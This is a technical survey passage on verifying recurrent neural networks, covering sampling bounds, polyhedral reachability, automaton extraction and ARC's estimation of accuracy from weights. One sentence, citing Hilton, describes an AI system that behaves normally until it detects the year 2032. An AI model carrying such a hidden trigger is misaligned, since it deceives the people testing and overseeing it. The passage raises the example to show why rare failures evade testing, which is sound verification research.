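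The simplest method is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws input sequences at random, runs the network on each one and counts the failures. In *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2020) applied this method to two RNNs that predict the next character of a text. They treated each network as a graph of states and transitions, and checked properties of single states as well as temporal properties, which concern the order of states along a run. Sampling a small fraction of the graph was usually enough for state properties, but temporal properties needed up to 20% of the computations. They concluded that neither network satisfied the properties often enough to count as safe.

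The number of runs needed for a given precision does not depend on the size of the graph, so measuring effort as a percentage of the graph is misleading.

### Two sample sizes

Computer scientists call a sampling result "probably approximately correct" if it comes with a margin of error ε and a confidence level. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) defines the procedure as returning an interval at most 2ε wide that contains the true value with a probability above the confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, fewer than one in a thousand repetitions of the whole experiment would produce an interval that misses the true value.

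To estimate a failure rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 38,000.

Showing that failures are rare takes fewer runs, provided that none occurs. If the true failure rate were 0.001 or more, each run would succeed with probability at most 0.999, and N runs in a row with probability at most 0.999^N. After about 6,900 runs this is below 0.001. The general formula is

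N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

| Aim, at 99.9% confidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 | 38,005 |
| Estimate it to within 0.001 | 3.8 million |
| Show it is below 0.001, with no failures seen | 6,908 |
| Show it is below 0.000001, with no failures seen | 6.9 million |

Neither formula depends on the horizon, the number of units or the weights, so a longer horizon only makes each run longer. One trial of the decision-making network takes 110 updates with 70 multiplications each, so 6,908 trials take about 53 million multiplications, which should take a laptop seconds at most. The invariant method took 19 minutes on average for each hard positive range. The samples also come from the full Gaussian distribution, whereas the widest range that Zhang and colleagues tested covers only 0.3% of even the easiest trials.

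### What sampling leaves out

If a network fails on one sequence in a million, a test of 6,908 runs has a 99.3% chance of missing the fault. Such a fault may not matter in a laboratory model, but it matters in a system that runs millions of times, or in one whose inputs are chosen by an opponent, who looks for the worst case and has no reason to follow the distribution.

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) adds that rare failures can become much more likely when the distribution changes. His example is an AI system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a fault that no number of samples from earlier years would reveal.

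A long horizon makes this problem worse for RNNs. Suppose each input is at most 1.1 times as probable in reality as under the assumed distribution. Over 50 independent steps the factors multiply, so a whole sequence can be up to 1.1^50, or about 117, times as probable. A failure rate below 0.001 under the assumed distribution then guarantees only a rate below 0.12 in reality.

The random-dot task shows the same effect. The best guess at whether the mean is 0.256 or 0.512 is right 67% of the time from one sample of evidence and 99.9% of the time from the average of 50. The distributions of whole trials at the two means therefore hardly overlap, and testing the network at one mean guarantees almost nothing about its behavior at the other. The number of test trials needed does not depend on the horizon, but a longer horizon makes the result depend more heavily on having the right distribution.

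In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso propose that correctness properties of neural networks should be probabilistic and that checking them will take both symbolic methods and sampling. The two could be combined for the decision-making network. At a given mean, at least 98% of trials fall within limits on each sample and on the average, so a proof that the network never fails within those limits would confine failures to the remaining 2%. Then 6,908 failure-free runs drawn from those remaining trials would show that the overall failure rate is below 0.00002. Sampling alone would need about 345,000 failure-free runs for the same result.

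### Polyhedra combined with sampling

Liang and colleagues also combine the two, but differently. When a property fails, their polyhedron-based tool uses sampling to measure how badly. They call the result a probability, but define it over outputs, as the volume of the reachable outputs that satisfy the property divided by the volume of all reachable outputs.

The share of output volume that satisfies a property can differ greatly from the probability that a random input satisfies it. In one step of the toy network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁), with x₁ uniform between −3 and 3, the property that the output is positive fails for half of the inputs. Those inputs all produce the output 0, a single point with no volume in the interval [0, 3], so the property holds for 100% of the output volume. For the same reason, the tool can discard lower-dimensional polyhedra without changing its answer, although much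 of the input probability may end up in them.

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Enclose the reachable outputs in a box of the same dimension. In a box of higher dimension, random points would almost never hit them.
2. Draw points uniformly from the box.
3. For each point, work backwards through the network to find out whether a permitted input produces it. A positive ReLU output has one possible input, an output of 0 has every input up to 0, and a negative output has none.
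4. Among the points that a permitted input can produce, count the share that satisfies the property.

Working backwards from an output can produce a huge number of candidates, so the tool keeps a limited sample of them and stops when none is left. It may therefore reject a reachable output because it kept the wrong candidates. The formula for the number of samples does not account for this error. Drawing inputs from their known distribution and running the network forwards avoids this error and gives the probability over inputs directly.

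Liang and colleagues tested five networks with random weights on sequences of three or six steps. Robustness checks, run on three of the networks, took 1, 6 and 15 seconds on average. For one sequence, the tool proved that the class stays the same if one number in the third input falls by up to 0.2 or rises by up to 0.05. When that number could rise by up to 0.1, only 70.5% of the output volume had the same class.

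They also checked properties of whole sequences, such as whether a network always chooses the second class when its inputs rise at every step. The network did so on only 17.4% of the output volume. No uniform distribution over all rising sequences exists, because the numbers in them have no upper limit. For unbounded sets, Liang and colleagues cut the volumes off at ±M and take the limit of the ratio of the volumes as M grows. Since none of the five networks was trained for a task, these results show only that the method runs on small examples.

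### Learning an automaton from the network

If a network reads symbols instead of real numbers, a verifier can replace it with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. An RNN that sorts sequences into two classes also accepts some and rejects others, so a verifier can learn an automaton that imitates it. Programs called model checkers can then prove properties of the automaton for sequences of every length.

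The standard learning algorithm is Angluin's L*. It runs the network on chosen sequences and records which ones it accepts. Suppose the network accepts the empty sequence, ab, abab and so on, and nothing else. L* builds a table like this:

| Sequence so far | Accepted now? | Accepted if b follows? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | yes |
| b | no | no |

The three rows differ, so the automaton needs at least three states. The sequence ab has the same answers as the empty sequence, so reading ab leads back to the first state.

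L* must also check whether its automaton matches the network on all sequences. Nobody can do this exactly for RNNs in general, so the learner compares the two on random sequences and accepts the automaton if they always agree. If they disagree on a sequence, the learner uses that sequence to refine the automaton. The process may never end, because an RNN can recognise sets of sequences that no finite automaton can, such as correctly nested parentheses of any depth. An extended version by Mayr and Yovine therefore limits the number of states and the length of the sequences it tries.

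*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) builds its models by clustering. In its experiments with 2 to 10 clusters, using more clusters usually made the model larger and more faithful, but on some datasets fidelity fell at some points as the number of clusters increased.

### What the guarantee covers

A model checker may find a forbidden sequence that the learned automaton accepts but the network rejects. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid such false alarms by learning an automaton for the violations themselves, the sequences that the network accepts and the property forbids. There are two main outcomes:

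- The automaton accepts at least one sequence. The learner has then seen the network violate the property, so the property is certainly false.
- The automaton accepts nothing and passes the random test. With confidence 1 − δ, a random sequence then violates the property with probability at most ε.

The second guarantee is the same as that of failure-free sampling, because an automaton that accepts nothing passes the test exactly when no sampled sequence violates the property. Learning therefore gives no stronger evidence than sampling that a property holds, but it is better at finding and describing violations.

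The guarantee also depends on how the tester draws sequences. Mayr and colleagues trained an RNN on correctly nested parentheses until it made no mistakes on 50,000 test sequences, then extracted automata from it. Tightening ε from 0.005 to 0.00005 increased the average test from 1,899 to 203,007 sequences, but the average time rose only from 3.1 to 10.0 seconds. Every automaton agreed with the RNN on all sequences in its final test, although no finite automaton can describe nesting of unlimited depth. This is probably because random strings of parentheses are seldom correctly nested and almost never deeply nested. A network that made mistakes only on deep nesting would pass the same test.

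### Results with learned automata

In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) check each intermediate automaton against the property while L* is still learning. If the automaton accepts a forbidden sequence, they run the network on it. If the network also accepts the sequence, they have found a real violation. If not, L* uses the sequence to refine the automaton. Once the automaton satisfies the property, they use random sampling to test whether it accepts everything the network accepts.

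They generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states, trained an LSTM to imitate each, and derived 138 specifications that the networks should satisfy. Every network was more than 95% accurate on its training data. Each method had ten minutes per specification:

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violation | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
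| Sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learn an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check during learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Sampling found the most violations. For at least 13 specifications, it found a violation and checking during learning did not. In each of these cases, checking during learning either ran out of time or wrongly answered "satisfied". Such wrong answers are consistent with its theorem, which guarantees only that violations are rare.

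The difference in speed between these two methods is weak evidence about the effect of learning. The published sampling procedure uses the formula for estimating a rate, with ε and δ apparently swapped. The swap doesn't affect the experiments, which set both to 0.0005. This formula requires 16.6 million runs, which would take about an hour and a half at the observed speed. Sampling therefore probably ran for its full ten minutes on each of the 16 specifications where it found no violation, which would account for about 70 seconds of its 92-second average. The formula for failure-free runs requires only 15,202 runs, which would take about five seconds, though stopping that early would also have missed some of the rarer violations.

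The stronger argument for automata is that the violations found with them are short and often generalise. In one case the network wrongly accepted the sequence abcee. In the learned automaton, abce forms a loop, and the network also wrongly accepted every sequence made of 1 to 100 repetitions of abce and then a final e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such loops for 81 of the 109 violations. A loop can therefore point to failures on much longer sequences, although each failure must still be confirmed by running the network.

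A second experiment used seven networks that recognise contact sequences, in which each person met the next in chronological order. They averaged 99% accuracy on test data. The specification required only that neighbours in an accepted sequence had met at some time. All seven networks violated it, and both sampling and checking during learning found a violation in about half a second on average. The violations found by checking during learning contained only two people, while the valid training sequences had between 5 and 15, so high accuracy under the training distribution did not prevent errors on shorter sequences.

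### Deriving accuracy from the weights

Sampling and automaton learning treat the network as a black box. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries instead to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights and the known distribution of its inputs. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks for this purpose, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on ReLU RNNs that take n numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and output the position of the second-largest. With d hidden units and no biases, such a network has d + d² + nd parameters.

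| Hidden units | Sequence length | Parameters | ReLUs when unrolled | Accuracy | Derived from the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | about 1 error in 13,000 | yes, almost exactly |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 12 | 98.5% | yes, about as efficiently as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 160 | 95.3% | no |

For sequences of two numbers, x and y, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC gives a version of the smallest network with weights set by hand. Its first step computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and its second step computes

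a′ = ReLU(y − a + b)

b′ = ReLU(a − b − y)

Because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is always x, a′ and b′ equal ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The score for the first position is a′ − b′, which equals y − x, and the score for the second is x − y. The network therefore picks the first position exactly when x is smaller than y. This proof covers all pairs of different real numbers and assumes no input distribution.

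The trained network has slightly different weights. ARC shows that the difference between its scores has the form px − qy, where p and q are positive and change only between a few wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In most of these regions the network is always right. In the two regions around the line x = y, p and q differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network errs in a thin wedge between that line and the line px = qy. Each of the two wedges has an angle of about 2⁻¹² radians. A pair of standard Gaussian numbers is equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is the total angle divided by a full circle:

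2 · 2⁻¹² / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. A test with 6,908 random pairs would see no error at all in 59% of cases.

The derivation also works for other distributions. If both numbers had a mean of 5 instead of 0, pairs would cluster around the line x = y, and the same wedges would give an error rate of roughly 1 in 1,500, whereas estimating the rate by sampling would require new samples.

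For the network with four hidden units, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of regions to check. The estimates are about as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC measured the error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, to rule out a lucky match on one network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time.

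### Where the derivation stalls

With 16 hidden units and ten inputs, the unrolled network has up to 2¹⁶⁰ activation patterns, too many to check region by region. ARC looked for groups of units with a recognisable function instead. Two units, u and v, approximately follow

u′ = ReLU(u + v)

v′ = ReLU(x − u − v)

Their sum is the largest input so far, or 0 if no input has been positive. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, the sum is 0.5, then 1.5, then 1.5. This is an inductive invariant, because if the sum is s and the next input is x, the next sum is s + ReLU(x − s), which is the larger of s and x. It therefore holds for every sequence length, as long as the weights are exactly these.

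Three more units build on this pair. One approximately computes the largest input so far minus the latest input, and the other two do the same with one particular earlier input left out. Leaving an input out is useful because when the largest is removed, the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten maxima with one input left out, using 22 units, and is right 99% of the time.

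But this explains only 5 of the trained network's 16 units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that are hard to describe this way, and ARC has not matched most of the trained units to those of the hand-built network. The weights also follow the simple rules only approximately, and ARC has not accounted for the resulting error, which matters more for the more complex units. The analysis therefore describes part of the mechanism but does not give a figure for the accuracy.

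Sampling is hard to beat. One run of this network takes 2,880 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and give the accuracy with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed an open challenge to match sampling's performance from the weights and would consider a solution a major breakthrough. It conjectures that, for any computing budget, there is a method at least as good as sampling, given suitable advice about the network. Eric writes in *ARC progress update* that outperforming random sampling became the organisation's more specific goal in 2025.

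ARC has reached that goal in a different setting. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes ARC's method for estimating the average output of wide feed-forward networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, without running the networks. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. Extending it to trained networks is still in progress, according to the paper's conclusion. Unrolled RNNs pose a further complication, since all their layers share the same weights and so are not independent random draws even before training.

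### Estimates and proofs

A figure derived from a network's weights is not necessarily a proof. ARC's calculation for the smallest network is close to a proof because it identifies the regions exactly and could calculate the remaining angles to within rounding error. If a derivation ignores small weights or treats nearly equal numbers as equal, its result can be too high or too low by an unknown amount. Sampling has an advantage here because a theorem gives its margin of error and confidence level.

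A proof about accuracy has to bound the true value. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for small transformers, a different kind of sequence model. One of its algorithms sorts input sequences into groups and counts a group as correct only if the model is right in the worst case the group allows, so the count can be too low but never too high.

A verifier could treat ARC's RNNs in the same way, by proving the answer correct on some regions of inputs and adding up the Gaussian probabilities of those regions. Because these RNNs have no biases, multiplying all inputs by a positive number multiplies all the scores by the same number, so the answer depends only on the proportions between the inputs. A proof for all sequences whose largest absolute value is 1 would therefore cover sequences of every scale, whereas bounded ranges for the decision-making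 network always leave out some Gaussian trials. The verifier would still have to handle up to 160 unstable ReLUs. It would also have to separate the regions where the answer is right from those where it is wrong, since the largest of the three networks is wrong on 4.7% of sequences.
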